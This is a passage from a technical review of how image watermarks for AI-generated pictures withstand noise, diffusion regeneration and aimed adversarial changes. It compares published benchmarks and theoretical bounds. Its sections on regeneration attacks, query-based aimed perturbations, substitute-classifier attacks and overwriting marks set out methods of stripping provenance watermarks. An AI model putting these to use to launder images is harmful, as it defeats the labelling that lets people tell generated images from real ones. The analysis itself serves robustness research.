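With α = 0.5, the pattern supplies half the variance. A small network then looks for traces of the pattern in the compressed representation of the finished image. When Kociszewski and colleagues trained this network only on undamaged images, it recognised 67% of marked images after Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. Training it on other kinds of damage, but not on Gaussian noise, raised that to 92%, and including Gaussian noise raised it to 99%. The mark and the test noise were the same each time, so nearly a third of the marked images still contained enough evidence to be recognised when the first detector missed them.

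SERUM trained its own detector on the kinds of damage used in the test, so the 92% may be the fairer figure to compare with RingID, which has no trained detector. By that figure, the two schemes are about level. The paper also sets a separate threshold for each kind of damage, as if the operator knew what had happened to the image, which helps every scheme in the table.

A stronger pattern survives noise better. The detector recognised 76% of the noisy marked images at α = 0.1, nearly 98% at α = 0.3, and 99.8% at α = 0.7.

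### Why running a diffusion model backwards amplifies noise

Detectors for Tree-Ring, RingID and GaussMarker must recover the starting noise from the finished image, a process called inversion. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (Yeh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that inversion makes these watermarks inherently fragile.

If two images differ slightly partway through generation, and the difference looks like noise to the model, each denoising step shrinks that difference. Going backwards has to undo the shrinking, so it enlarges the difference. Write $\bar\alpha_t$ for the share of the variance at step $t$ that belongs to the picture rather than to noise. Yeh and colleagues show that one backward step can enlarge a difference by at most

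$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} .$$

Multiplying these factors over all the steps cancels everything except the first and last terms. In Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the noise share is about 0.00085 at the picture end and almost 1 at the other, so inversion could make a small disturbance at most about 34 times as large.

That is an upper limit, and typical damage is far below it. Differences that the model treats as picture content shrink during inversion. Kociszewski and colleagues applied random transformations to 1,000 images and measured the effect. The damaged and undamaged versions were 103 apart on average in the compressed representation and 117 apart after inversion, an increase of 14%. Two unrelated maps of starting noise would be about 181 apart. If the recovered maps have the statistics of ordinary starting noise, a distance of 117 corresponds to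 a correlation of almost 0.6 between the damaged and undamaged versions, which is usually more than enough for a mark spread over thousands of values to survive.

Yeh and colleagues' argument about false positives is better supported. A Tree-Ring detector measures the distance between the recovered pattern and the key, and calls the image marked if the distance is below a threshold $R$. In their set-up, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% gives $R$ = 77. Most unmarked images are above this threshold, and noise increases the distance for marked images. A lower FPR requires a smaller $R$, so less noise is enough to make the detector miss a marked image. Inversion is inexact, so even an undamaged marked image has a nonzero distance. If $R$ is smaller than that distance, detection fails without any noise.

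If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked images follow bell curves of equal width, tightening the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would lower RingID's detection rate from the table's 92% to roughly 75%, and Stable Signature's from 49% to roughly 21%. SERUM would still detect roughly 95% of watermarked images. The *WAVES* results suggest that the 21% estimate is too low, though the two teams used different versions of Stable Signature.

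Yeh and colleagues also give a formula for how much damage a watermark can tolerate, but it is of little use for plain noise. The formula rates a distortion by how much it can increase the distance between two images. Adding the same noise to both images leaves that distance unchanged, so faint and overwhelming noise get the same rating. The strength of the noise enters only through a separate condition. The proofs also assume an ideal denoiser and exact invertibility, which the team acknowledges may not hold in practice.

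They conclude that designers should use post-hoc schemes instead of marks of this kind. The noise measurements don't support that as a general rule. In the table above, both schemes that rely on inversion withstand Gaussian noise better than TrustMark, which is post-hoc, and far better than Stable Signature, which also doesn't use inversion. StegaStamp does better still, but its mark is more visible.

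### A wider field

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It tested 32 schemes (26 post-hoc and six built into a generator) against 34 attacks, on 1,000 images from each of two collections, at an FPR of 0.01%. It classes mild noise as a weak attack. As noise strength increased, most schemes lost accuracy gradually, as spread patterns should, rather than collapsing suddenly like marks hidden in narrow bins. Two schemes held up exceptionally well even under very strong noise: Watermark Anything, a neural scheme from 2024, and DCT-CAISS, a spread-spectrum design from 2011 that uses no neural network. The correlation formula predicts DCT-CAISS's resistance to noise.

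Abud and colleagues set their thresholds with the coin-flip formula, so they checked it under noise. They used TrustMark to extract messages from 100,000 unmarked photographs and compared the resulting thresholds with the formula's. The extracted bits were not perfectly fair and independent, but for false positive rates of 1% or less, the two methods' detection rates differed only slightly at every noise level. This result is reassuring but covers only one scheme.

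Message length complicates any ranking at a fixed FPR. To keep false alarms below 0.01%, a detector needs 26 of 30 bits to match (87%), but only about 62% of 256 bits or 56% of 1,024 bits. If noise leaves each bit with an 80% chance of being right, the detector recognises about a quarter of the images with a 30-bit mark and practically all of those with a 256-bit mark. Longer messages don't help indefinitely, because spreading the same invisible change over more bits makes each one weaker. The 1,024-bit ChunkySeal was no more robust overall than the 256-bit PixelSeal.

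Watermarks also tend to survive noise better in larger images. Most schemes work at a fixed internal size, typically 224 to 512 pixels across, and the decoder shrinks larger images before reading them. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the noise. Reducing an image of 2,040 by 1,300 pixels to 256 by 256 merges about 40 pixels into one, so independent noise of σ = 0.1 reaches the decoder as roughly 0.016. The PSNR of the full-size image is still 20 dB, so a noise level is hard to interpret without the image size. Abud and colleagues found that, across all their attacks combined, the average share of wrong bits fell from 20.8% on their smallest images to 14.7% on their largest.

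### Paying for robustness with visibility

StegaStamp scored perfectly under noise, but its mark was also the most visible by the measures Abud and colleagues used. Of all the post-hoc schemes they tested, it had the lowest PSNR, the lowest structural similarity and the worst perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the original. Lowering PSNR by 10 dB makes the mark about three times as large, and the noise it can withstand grows roughly in proportion. InvisMark, at the other extreme, reaches a PSNR of about 50 dB and is still reasonably robust.

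Comparing schemes at equal visibility is difficult because automatic measures of visibility give conflicting results. In *WARP*, one version of the HiDDeN scheme has a moderate PSNR and structural similarity, yet it scores worst of all on a neural network measure of image quality that doesn't use the original image. DWT-SVM, an older transform-based scheme, scores fairly well on structural similarity but among the worst on LPIPS.

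Watermarks in the starting noise are even harder to assess, because they change the shape or perspective of objects in the picture and leave no unmarked original for comparison. Researchers often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real photographs, with lower scores being better. Kociszewski and colleagues found that RingID raised the FID of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 18.4 to 20.2, while Abud and colleagues found that it lowered the FID slightly, from 25.4 to 25.2. The two teams used different settings, but FID is a poor basis for judging how much robustness reduces image quality if it can rise in one study and fall in another.

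Human judgement avoids some of these problems. Gowal and colleagues measured visibility by how much more often raters reported artefacts in marked images than in unmarked ones, including deliberately difficult images. They set the strength of each distortion by hand, judging when an image looked heavily tampered with. By these measures, SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, was both the least visible and the most robust of the post-hoc schemes they compared. If that result holds up, a designer can make a mark more robust than current rivals without making it easier to see. But the robustness figure is an average over many distortions, so it doesn't show how well the mark survives noise alone. Google also ran the comparison on its own product, and SynthID is not among the 32 schemes in *WARP*.

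### Noise beside other everyday damage

Noise is one of the less efficient ways to remove a watermark. In the *WAVES* ranking of 26 attacks, noise ranked 8th against Stable Signature, 16th against Tree-Ring and 24th against StegaStamp. JPEG compression removed more marks than noise with less damage to the image, as measured by the benchmark's combined quality score, leaving average detection at 79% for Stable Signature and 93% for Tree-Ring. Abud and colleagues also found JPEG compression more efficient than noise when they compared the share of wrong bits at equal structural similarity.

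Rotation weakens watermark detection much more than noise does. In *WAVES*, rotating images by 9 to 45 degrees cut average detection to 59% for Stable Signature, 38% for Tree-Ring and 36% for StegaStamp, which noise had not affected at all. The combined quality score rates rotation as more harmful to the image than noise, largely because several of its measures compare images pixel by pixel. But a viewer can still make out everything in a tilted photograph, whereas grain at 20 dB hides fine detail. For most purposes, noise is therefore an even worse way to remove a watermark than the rankings suggest.

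Noise can still matter when combined with other distortions. When *WAVES* applied blur, noise and compression together, each at less than half its full range, StegaStamp's average fell to 85% and Stable Signature's to 30%. Blur probably caused most of the drop, since blur alone defeated Stable Signature at every strength tested.

Plain noise is a minor threat to the sturdier current schemes because it makes the picture unpleasant to look at well before it removes the mark. Stable Signature is more vulnerable, though about half of its marks survived noise that anyone would notice. However, an attacker can add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, which in *WAVES* left almost none of Stable Signature's marks detectable.

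## What changes when the noise is followed by a denoiser?

Regeneration adds noise to a watermarked image, then uses a denoiser or generative model to rebuild a clean image from the noisy one. The noise can go into the pixels or into a compressed form of the image. Because viewers see only the rebuilt image, the noise can be much stronger than they would tolerate. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, did this to watermarked photographs with a diffusion model. By a rough calculation, the noise at their mildest setting would have lowered the PSNR to about 15 dB if it had not been removed. After denoising, the photographs had a PSNR of about 30 dB.

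### Why the denoiser leaves the mark out

A denoiser is a network trained on many ordinary pictures to turn a noisy image into a plausible clean one. It learns to produce natural shapes and textures. Hardly any of its training pictures contain a particular watermark's secret pattern, so nothing in training leads it to put that pattern back once noise has covered it.

A simple case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take again the faint pattern of size Δ = 4.43 across a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, where $s$ is the spread that the picture's own detail adds to the detector's sum. Suppose the detail follows a bell curve, and the generator draws a new picture at random from all those that fit the noisy one. Of whatever the noisy picture contains along the pattern, the generator then keeps only the fraction

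$$g = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

and fills in the rest with new detail. The mark shrinks from Δ to $g\Delta$, while the variation between pictures returns to $s$. The separation becomes

$$d' = \frac{g\Delta}{s} = \frac{\Delta s}{s^2+\sigma^2},$$

compared with $\Delta/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ for plain noise. Noise alone leaves a fraction $\sqrt{g}$ of the original separation, and regeneration leaves $g$. So where noise would cut the separation to a tenth, regeneration cuts it to a hundredth.

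| Noise level σ | Quiet pattern (s = 0.05), noise only | Quiet pattern, regenerated | Busy pattern (s = 0.25), noise only | Busy pattern, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 5.2 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.5 |

The quiet pattern, with $s$ = 0.05, sits where photographs have little energy. This made it the better choice against plain noise, but it is the worse choice against strong regeneration because the generator treats almost everything there as noise. At σ = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would recognise about 1% of regenerated pictures with the quiet pattern and 67% of those with the busy one. If regeneration replaced all of the quiet detail but left the larger shapes intact, the PSNR would be about 23 dB, compared with 6 dB after the noise alone.

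Photographs don't follow bell curves, and a trained network is much better at separating detail from noise than this model assumes. Measurements support the same conclusion, though less clearly. He and colleagues also measured what regeneration changes in a picture marked with EditGuard. About 44% of the energy of that change lies in the middle and high frequencies, which hold most of the mark but only 13% of the energy in natural images. Regeneration therefore changes fine detail disproportionately. But the other 56% lies in the low frequencies, so they overstate the effect when they describe regeneration as targeting the mark's own bands. They also estimated that, to a first approximation, the change cancelled about 43% of the mark's effect on EditGuard's decoder, which would weaken the mark without erasing it.

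### A guarantee that covers every detector

Zhao and colleagues prove that regeneration with enough noise defeats any detector whatsoever, including ones that nobody has built yet. For a detector with a given false positive rate, the share of marked images that it misses is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. The watermark size Δ is the distance between the marked and original images in pixels. σ is the level of the noise added to either the pixels or the output of a compressing network. After compression, the two images are at most $L\Delta$ apart. For noise added straight to the pixels, $L$ = 1.

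If σ = 1.16Δ and $L$ = 1, then $L\Delta/\sigma$ is 0.86. At a false positive rate of 1%, the lower bound on the miss rate is Φ(2.33 − 0.86) = 0.93, so no detector can recognise more than about 7% of the marked images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 1.3%.

The proof compares one original with its marked copy. Adding noise to each gives a distribution of possible noisy images. The two distributions have the same shape, and their centres are at most $L\Delta$ apart. The best possible test uses both centres and measures only where a noisy image falls along the line between them, and its separation is at most $L\Delta/\sigma$. The denoiser's only input is the noisy image, and no processing of that image can make it easier to tell which distribution it came from.

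In pixel space, this is the separation Δ/σ for a detector that has the unmarked original, as in the 1996 scheme of Cox and colleagues. The theorem adds to the earlier formulas by showing that an attacker can clean up the noisy picture without making the mark any easier to detect. It doesn't show that the noise itself hides the mark any better than those formulas predicted.

A second theorem covers the quality of the denoised image. Suppose a denoiser, given a noisy copy of the unmarked original, produces an image within some distance of that original in 99% of attempts. Given an equally noisy copy of the marked image, it will come within the same distance of the *unmarked* original almost as often. With $\sigma = L\Delta$, a 1% failure rate rises to at most about 9%, and a 0.1% failure rate to at most about 2%. The theorem doesn't specify the distance, which depends on the denoiser and increases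 with stronger noise.

Saberi and colleagues reached a similar result independently, for whole collections of images. After regeneration, the share of marked images that a detector misses and the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags add up to at least

$$1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}\right),$$

where guessing gives a total of 1. As before, $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the variance that still belongs to the picture when the denoising starts. The error function, erf, climbs from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the unmarked images to turn them into the marked collection.

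The two bounds share a core formula. A diffusion model shrinks the picture while it adds noise, so the effective noise level is $\sigma = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. With that substitution, the formula gives the smallest possible total error for two bell curves that are $W/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. For the separation of 0.86 in the example, the total error is at least 0.67.

### How much noise the guarantees need

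A mark that leaves the PSNR at 40 dB has a size of 4.43 in the example picture. The 93% guarantee therefore needs noise of 5.1 on each value, more than five times the range from black to white. To estimate the brightness of any area to within 0.1, a denoiser would have to average about 2,600 values, or a block of about 30 by 30 pixels in all three colours. The picture holds only about 75 such blocks, so nearly all the detail in the denoised picture would have to come from the denoiser rather than the original.

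Adding the noise to a compressed form of the image could help a great deal if compression removes most of the mark, which would make $L$ small. Rounding off the last digits of each pixel completely removes a mark in the lowest binary digit, so $L$ is 0. Blurring does nearly the same to a mark in high frequencies. For the neural encoders inside diffusion models, Zhao and colleagues know of no useful general limit on $L$, and they warn that it could be well above 1 if a designer matched the mark to a weakness of the encoder. $L$ can be computed for a particular image by encoding it with and without the mark, and they report that encoders shrink existing marks substantially.

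To check the theorem, they regenerated 500 photographs marked with DwtDctSvd, an older frequency-transform scheme, with $L$ = 1 as a safe ceiling and σ = 1.16Δ. The real detector did worse than the theorem's best possible detector, which they present as confirmation. But the noise levels are hard to reconcile with the size of the mark. Their diffusion attacks used noise levels from 0.10 to 0.57, which would make Δ at most 0.49. DwtDctSvd's mark had a PSNR of 39.4 dB in the same experiments, so its size measured in pixel values is about 4.8 for a 256 by 256 picture and more for a larger one. Either the encoder shrank the mark at least about tenfold, or they measured Δ on a different scale.

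Saberi and colleagues measured marks before and after a different encoder and found no reduction close to tenfold. The average size of the mark rose from 5.5 to 6.7 for DwtDctSvd, from 4.2 to 8.5 for RivaGAN, a neural post-hoc scheme, and from 17 to 118 for StegaStamp. Units in a compressed representation are arbitrary, so these results don't settle what happened in the other team's encoder, but they don't support the idea that neural compression generally shrinks these marks enough for the theorem to cover them.

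The paper's own bound has the same difficulty. The Wasserstein distance is computationally demanding, so the paper instead uses the average distance between each marked image and its original. This is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance, so the substitution can weaken the bound but keeps it valid. For a fixed pattern added to every picture, the two distances are equal. At the paper's middle setting, denoising starts a fifth of the way along the noise schedule. With the schedule from the paper's illustration and the usual 1,000 steps, σ is about 0.68. The total error for RivaGAN is then guaranteed to be at least about 0.002, so the theorem allows a nearly perfect detector. RivaGAN's actual detector fell to an AUROC of 0.62, not far above guessing. Guaranteeing a total error of at least 0.5 would require a distance below 0.92.

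The successful attacks therefore seem to fall far outside the range of the theorems' guarantees, and they must have worked for other reasons. The capacity formula for Gaussian content shows that a 40 dB mark can still carry about 350 readable bits after noise of 0.2. The generator may have overwritten much of that evidence with new texture, as in the simple model above. The detectors may also have failed to read what was left, since nobody had trained them on regenerated images.

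The compression step alone can be enough to remove a watermark. Zhao and colleagues also ran images through variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, adding no noise beyond what such networks produce internally. This removed watermarks about as well as diffusion did for three of the four schemes they tested, although they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly cover this method.

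Saberi and colleagues also tried blurring or compressing the regenerated RivaGAN images before running the detector, in case an artefact was interfering with detection, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.60. A detector trained on regenerated images would be a better test of how much evidence of the watermark survives, since similar training helped SERUM greatly against plain noise.

### What regeneration removes, and what it costs

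Zhao and colleagues tested four post-hoc schemes on 500 photographs and 500 generated images, at a false positive rate of about 1%. Regeneration removed more than 99% of the marks of DwtDctSvd, RivaGAN and SSL. They could remove 98% of RivaGAN's marks while keeping the PSNR above 30 dB. Only diffusion with a lot of noise removed StegaStamp's mark. Its marked images had a PSNR of 28.5 dB, against 39 to 42 dB for the other schemes, which makes its mark roughly four times as large.

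The results from Saberi and colleagues show the same dependence on size. They added the noise directly to the pixels of 100 photographs and their marked versions, and started the denoising at three points along the noise schedule:

| Scheme | Average size of the mark, in pixels | AUROC, start at 10% | AUROC, start at 20% | AUROC, start at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.2 | 0.655 | 0.623 | 0.579 |
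| DwtDctSvd | 5.5 | 0.560 | 0.564 | 0.555 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.3 | 0.876 | 0.644 | 0.568 |
| StegaStamp | 17.4 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.781 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.6 | 0.996 | 0.976 | 0.928 |

The size of a watermark doesn't fully determine how well it survives, since RivaGAN has the smallest mark but survives slightly better than DwtDctSvd. The PSNR was about 30 to 32 dB at the mildest setting and 24 to 25 dB at the strongest, where the team thought the changes would be too great for some uses.

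In *WAVES*, the comparison with plain noise is direct. These are average detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, over all the strengths tested, with the benchmark's combined score for lost quality (lower is better):

| Treatment | Stable Signature | Tree-Ring | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 87.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 0.36–0.40 |
| Compression by a VAE | 51.6% | 83.2% | 100% | 0.34–0.35 |
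| Diffusion regeneration | 0.1% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Diffusion regeneration, twice | 0.1% | 51.0% | 94.1% | 0.33–0.37 |
| Diffusion regeneration, four times | 0.0% | 44.3% | 90.9% | 0.44–0.48 |

One round of diffusion regeneration removed more watermarks than plain noise did for all three schemes, and it damaged the image less. Repeating it helped little against StegaStamp, whose detection rate stayed above 70% at every strength.

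Stable Signature fails almost completely because the generator's retrained decoder adds the mark, and regeneration rebuilds the pixels with a different decoder. *WAVES* gives this explanation, but the mark is already in the pixels that go into the encoder, so the encoder must also lose it. This seems plausible, since the retrained decoder's output has to look like the ordinary decoder's, and an encoder may well compress two such similar pictures to nearly the same thing. The benchmark also passed images through VAEs closely related to the generator's own, without diffusion. This did less visible damage than any treatment in the table, yet it cut Stable Signature's average to 21.7%.

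In the last two tables, Tree-Ring survives better than StegaStamp when noise is added to the pixels, but StegaStamp survives better when noise is added to the compressed form, as in *WAVES*. In both cases, the watermark with the larger mark survives better. Tree-Ring's mark measures 118 in pixels, compared with 17 for StegaStamp, while after compression StegaStamp's measures 118 and Tree-Ring's 53. The two teams used different models, images and scores, so this may be partly luck, but it is what we would expect if survival depends on the size of the mark in the form that receives the noise.

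These schemes come from research groups, but the most widely used watermarks belong to companies. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MARKNULL* that they removed Google's SynthID-Image with a 100% success rate while keeping the pictures at high visual quality.

The quality figures probably understate the damage that regeneration does. Grain visibly hides detail, but a generator replaces detail with something that looks right, so a viewer may not notice that small print has changed or that a face is slightly different. PSNR and structural similarity also penalise blur too little, as Zhao and colleagues point out about their own VAE results, which score well but look soft. None of the measures in these three studies directly tests whether a sign is still readable or a person still recognisable. This hardly matters for a decorative illustration, but a photograph meant as evidence may lose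 much more of its usefulness than a PSNR of 30 dB suggests.

### Does Tree-Ring resist regeneration?

Zhao and colleagues proposed semantic watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, as a defence. Tree-Ring's mark alters the whole layout of the image, so Δ is far too large for their theorem to guarantee anything. In their test, its detector still recognised 100% of images made from photo captions and 99.8% of those made from users' prompts after diffusion regeneration. *WAVES* contradicts this result, reporting that detection fell below 95% at every strength of diffusion regeneration and averaged 61.2%.

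The first result comes from a looser test, with a false positive rate of 1% instead of the 0.1% in *WAVES*. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detection rate of 61% at the strict threshold corresponds to roughly 85% at the loose one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the amount of noise. Zhao and colleagues attacked Tree-Ring only at 60 noise steps, but they went up to 200 steps against the four post-hoc schemes and needed heavy noise to remove StegaStamp. Their test therefore can't establish that Tree-Ring is sturdier.

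Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUROC of 0.976 that Saberi and colleagues report for Tree-Ring means that the detector recognises only about 38% of marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their 0.928 means about 15%. They concluded that regeneration doesn't work against Tree-Ring, but their 100 images are too few to measure such a low false positive rate directly. On this reading, the three sets of results agree fairly well. Tree-Ring holds up against mild regeneration if the operator accepts one false alarm in a hundred, but otherwise the detector misses a large share of marked images.

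Tree-Ring is also weaker than its large Δ of 118 suggests. That Δ is the distance between a marked image and the rather different image that the model would have made without the mark. A far smaller change aimed at the detector is enough to defeat it.

### Editing that regenerates by accident

Many image editors now work in much the same way as these attacks. To insert an object, drag part of a picture to a new place or carry out a written instruction, they add noise to a compressed form of the image and then denoise it under the user's guidance. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, argue that this can erase a watermark when nobody intended to. They describe the loss with a signal-to-noise ratio:

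$$\text{SNR}(t) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\lVert J_x\delta\rVert^2}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,d}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change that the watermark makes to the pixels, and $J_x$ describes how the encoder responds to small changes in the picture $x$, so $J_x\delta$ is the mark as it appears in the compressed form, which has $d$ values. A stronger edit means more noise and a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$. According to the paper, the mark becomes statistically indistinguishable from the noise as the ratio approaches zero.

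The formula describes an average value fairly well, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a detector adds up the evidence from all $d$ values. If the detector has the original, the squared separation is $d$ times the ratio. In the example picture with noise of 0.1, the ratio is only 0.01, but with 196,608 values the separation is still 44.

Gu and colleagues also bound the total information about the message that survives, and this bound does take every value into account. It goes to zero as $\bar\alpha_t$ does, but so does the information about the picture. At the extreme, as Zhao and colleagues note about their own theorem, the output no longer depends on the input. Gu and colleagues' paper can't show how many marks disappear at the noise levels editors use in practice, because the numbers in its results tables are, as the paper states, hypothetical.

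A small retouch needs little noise and may leave a watermark readable if it is well spread across the image. Inserting an object usually takes more noise, because the model has to invent shadows, reflections and edges that fit the scene. The European code groups regeneration with deliberate attacks, but someone who asks an image editor to put a lamp on a table in a watermarked photograph may be running nearly the same process.

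## Why does aimed noise need to be so much smaller than random noise?

Plain noise and regeneration require no information about the detector. An attacker who knows something about the detector can choose the direction of a change as well as its size. A change too faint to see may then defeat a watermark that survives heavy random noise.

### One direction among 196,608

Take again the colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with a faint pattern $u$ of size Δ = 4.43 and a spread between pictures of $s$ = 0.05. At a false positive rate of 0.1% the threshold is 3.09 × 0.05, or about 0.15, so the average marked picture scores 4.28 above it. Adding a change $r$ to the picture moves the score by

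$$\langle r, u\rangle = \lVert r\rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where θ is the angle between the change and the pattern. If the change points straight against the pattern, its whole length counts. A length of 4.28 then makes the detector miss half of the marked pictures. Spread over all the values, that is about 2.5 steps each on the 0–255 scale, at a PSNR of 40 dB. It is no more visible than the watermark was, because it mostly just takes the watermark out again.

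Random noise of the same length has no preferred direction, so its squared length divides about evenly among $n$ perpendicular directions. The part along any one of them is typically the length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. Here $n$ is 196,608 and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 443, so the noise moves the score by about 0.01 and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Shifting the score by 4.28 would typically take noise about 443 times as long, with a standard deviation more than four times the range from black to white.

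The factor of 443 applies when random and aimed noise shift the score by the same amount. If the operator raises the threshold to hold the false positive rate at 0.1% under noise, random noise with σ = 1.43 is enough to make the detector miss half of the marked pictures. This noise is about 150 times as long as the aimed change.

A detector that reads a message has an even closer boundary. Suppose the same watermark carries 32 bits, each with its own share of the pattern. If we ignore the picture's own contribution, a push of 0.78 reverses one bit, which is enough to spoil the message, at a PSNR of about 55 dB. A detector that requires 25 matching bits, for a false positive rate of about 0.1%, fails once eight are wrong, which takes a push of 2.2.

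### Detectors without a fixed pattern

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves the $\sqrt{n}$ relation for linear classifiers in general. Trained decoders aren't linear, but the relation still holds approximately if the boundary between "marked" and "unmarked" is nearly flat around the picture. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives the conditions for this and covers attackers who can only partly aim their noise. If an attacker can pick the best change within $m$ randomly chosen directions, that change has to be about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the best change overall.

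With 1% of the directions available, the factor is 10 instead of 443, so an attacker who can use only a small part of the space keeps most of the advantage of aiming. The team tested this on networks that recognise digits and objects, and the average noise lengths were within 10% of the prediction for every share of directions from a quarter down to 1%. They didn't measure the fully random case in the same way, and the prediction for that case needs a much flatter boundary. For watermark decoders, 443 is best used as a guide to the scale of the effect.

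### With the decoder, or with answers from it

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (*Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, 2023) tested aimed changes on two trained schemes, HiDDeN and UDH. In one setting, the attacker has the decoder but doesn't know the message or the threshold. The resulting changes were too small to notice. When the team limited noise, blur, compression and brightness changes to the same size, they never defeated the detector.

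An attacker who flips too many of the watermark's bits can be detected. If every bit is reversed, the decoded message matches 0% of the secret message, which practically never happens by chance. Jiang and colleagues proposed a detector that flags suspiciously low agreement as well as high agreement. It catches such pictures, but not ones whose decoded message looks random.

In the other setting, the attacker can only submit pictures and get a yes or no from the detector on whether each is watermarked. The table gives results for 100 small photographs with a 30-bit HiDDeN watermark and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Each treatment was strong enough to defeat the detector almost every time.

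| Treatment | Largest change to any value, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|
| Aimed change, after 30 queries per image | 0.032 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.109 |
| JPEG compression | 0.211 |
| Blur | 0.395 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.439 |

Comparing the largest change to any single value exaggerates the advantage of the aimed change. Gaussian noise usually changes at least one of the 49,152 values in such a picture by more than four times the standard deviation, so a largest change of 0.109 corresponds to σ of about 0.025 and a PSNR of 32 dB. An aimed change that moved every value by 0.032 would have a PSNR of 30 dB, which is slightly worse. The advantage after 30 queries may therefore come largely from the choice of measure. The evidence for an advantage is stronger with a limit of 2,000 queries, where Jiang and colleagues found that aimed changes were also much smaller by Euclidean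 distance and reduced structural similarity less.

HiDDeN was also easy to attack here because the team had trained this version without distortions. After training with noise, blur, compression and aimed changes, the attacker needed larger changes or more queries, but the changes still did little visible harm. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness to training decoders only on random distortions. That can't be the whole explanation, since Jiang and colleagues also trained with aimed ones.

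An attacker without access to the decoder or its outputs can train a substitute, but this often failed. Two decoders trained by the same method extract different messages from the same picture, so a change aimed at one may do little to the other. The success rate dropped to zero when the detector used stricter thresholds for calling a picture clean.

For some schemes, an attacker needs only the encoder to remove a watermark. Abud and colleagues marked pictures twice with the same scheme and found that for most schemes the second mark effectively removed the first. Most trained post-hoc schemes have no secret key, so the encoder changes the same features each time, and the attack damages the picture only as much as adding another invisible watermark would. Schemes with a key can survive if the second mark uses a different key. Of the schemes tested, only DCT-CAISS, a spread-spectrum scheme,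 strongly resisted being overwritten by a second mark of its own.

### With a collection of marked images

Saberi and colleagues assumed an attacker with no access to the detector. They trained an ordinary image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images until it told them apart with more than 99.8% accuracy. They then made small changes to images, designed to fool this substitute, and ran the real detector on the changed images. They again measured the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

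Aimed changes of at most 2/255 per value lowered Tree-Ring's AUROC to 0.14. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, such a change has a length of at most 3.5, compared with 118 for Tree-Ring's mark. The random noise used for comparison was up to 4/255 in either direction, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.009. That is less than half the mildest level in *WAVES*, where Tree-Ring held up well against much stronger random noise.

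An AUROC below 0.5 means that unmarked images usually scored higher than marked ones, which removal alone would not produce. Saberi and colleagues altered both groups to make marked images look unmarked and unmarked images look marked. The 0.14 therefore overstates how thoroughly the attack removes marks. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can fall this low even if no unmarked image passes a realistic threshold.

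*WAVES* gives a cleaner measure, the true positive rate for altered marked images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These are averages over all strengths tested, with the benchmark's combined score for lost quality:

| What the attacker has | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss (Tree-Ring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain noise) | 98.0% | 87.0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| The generator's own image encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.25 |
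| Marked and unmarked images from the generator | 49.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.15 |
| Marked images from two users | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.14 |
| Marked images and ordinary photographs | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 0.05 |

Against Tree-Ring, aimed changes removed far more marks than noise did and reduced quality much less. The attack in the third row needs unmarked output, which a company that marks everything would never release. The fourth is more realistic because it needs only marked output from two accounts with different messages. When ordinary photographs were used as the unmarked examples, the attack failed completely, probably because the substitute learned to distinguish photographs from generated images instead of detecting the watermark.

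The successful substitutes hadn't learned Tree-Ring's pattern either. The detector starts its inversion from the picture's encoded form, and *WAVES* found that the aimed changes disturbed that whole form and the watermark with it. Attempts to add the watermark to clean images failed, as one would expect, since that requires producing the right pattern. Tree-Ring therefore seems to be vulnerable because certain tiny pixel changes have large effects on the encoder's output. Those changes are easier to find when generators share a publicly available encoder.

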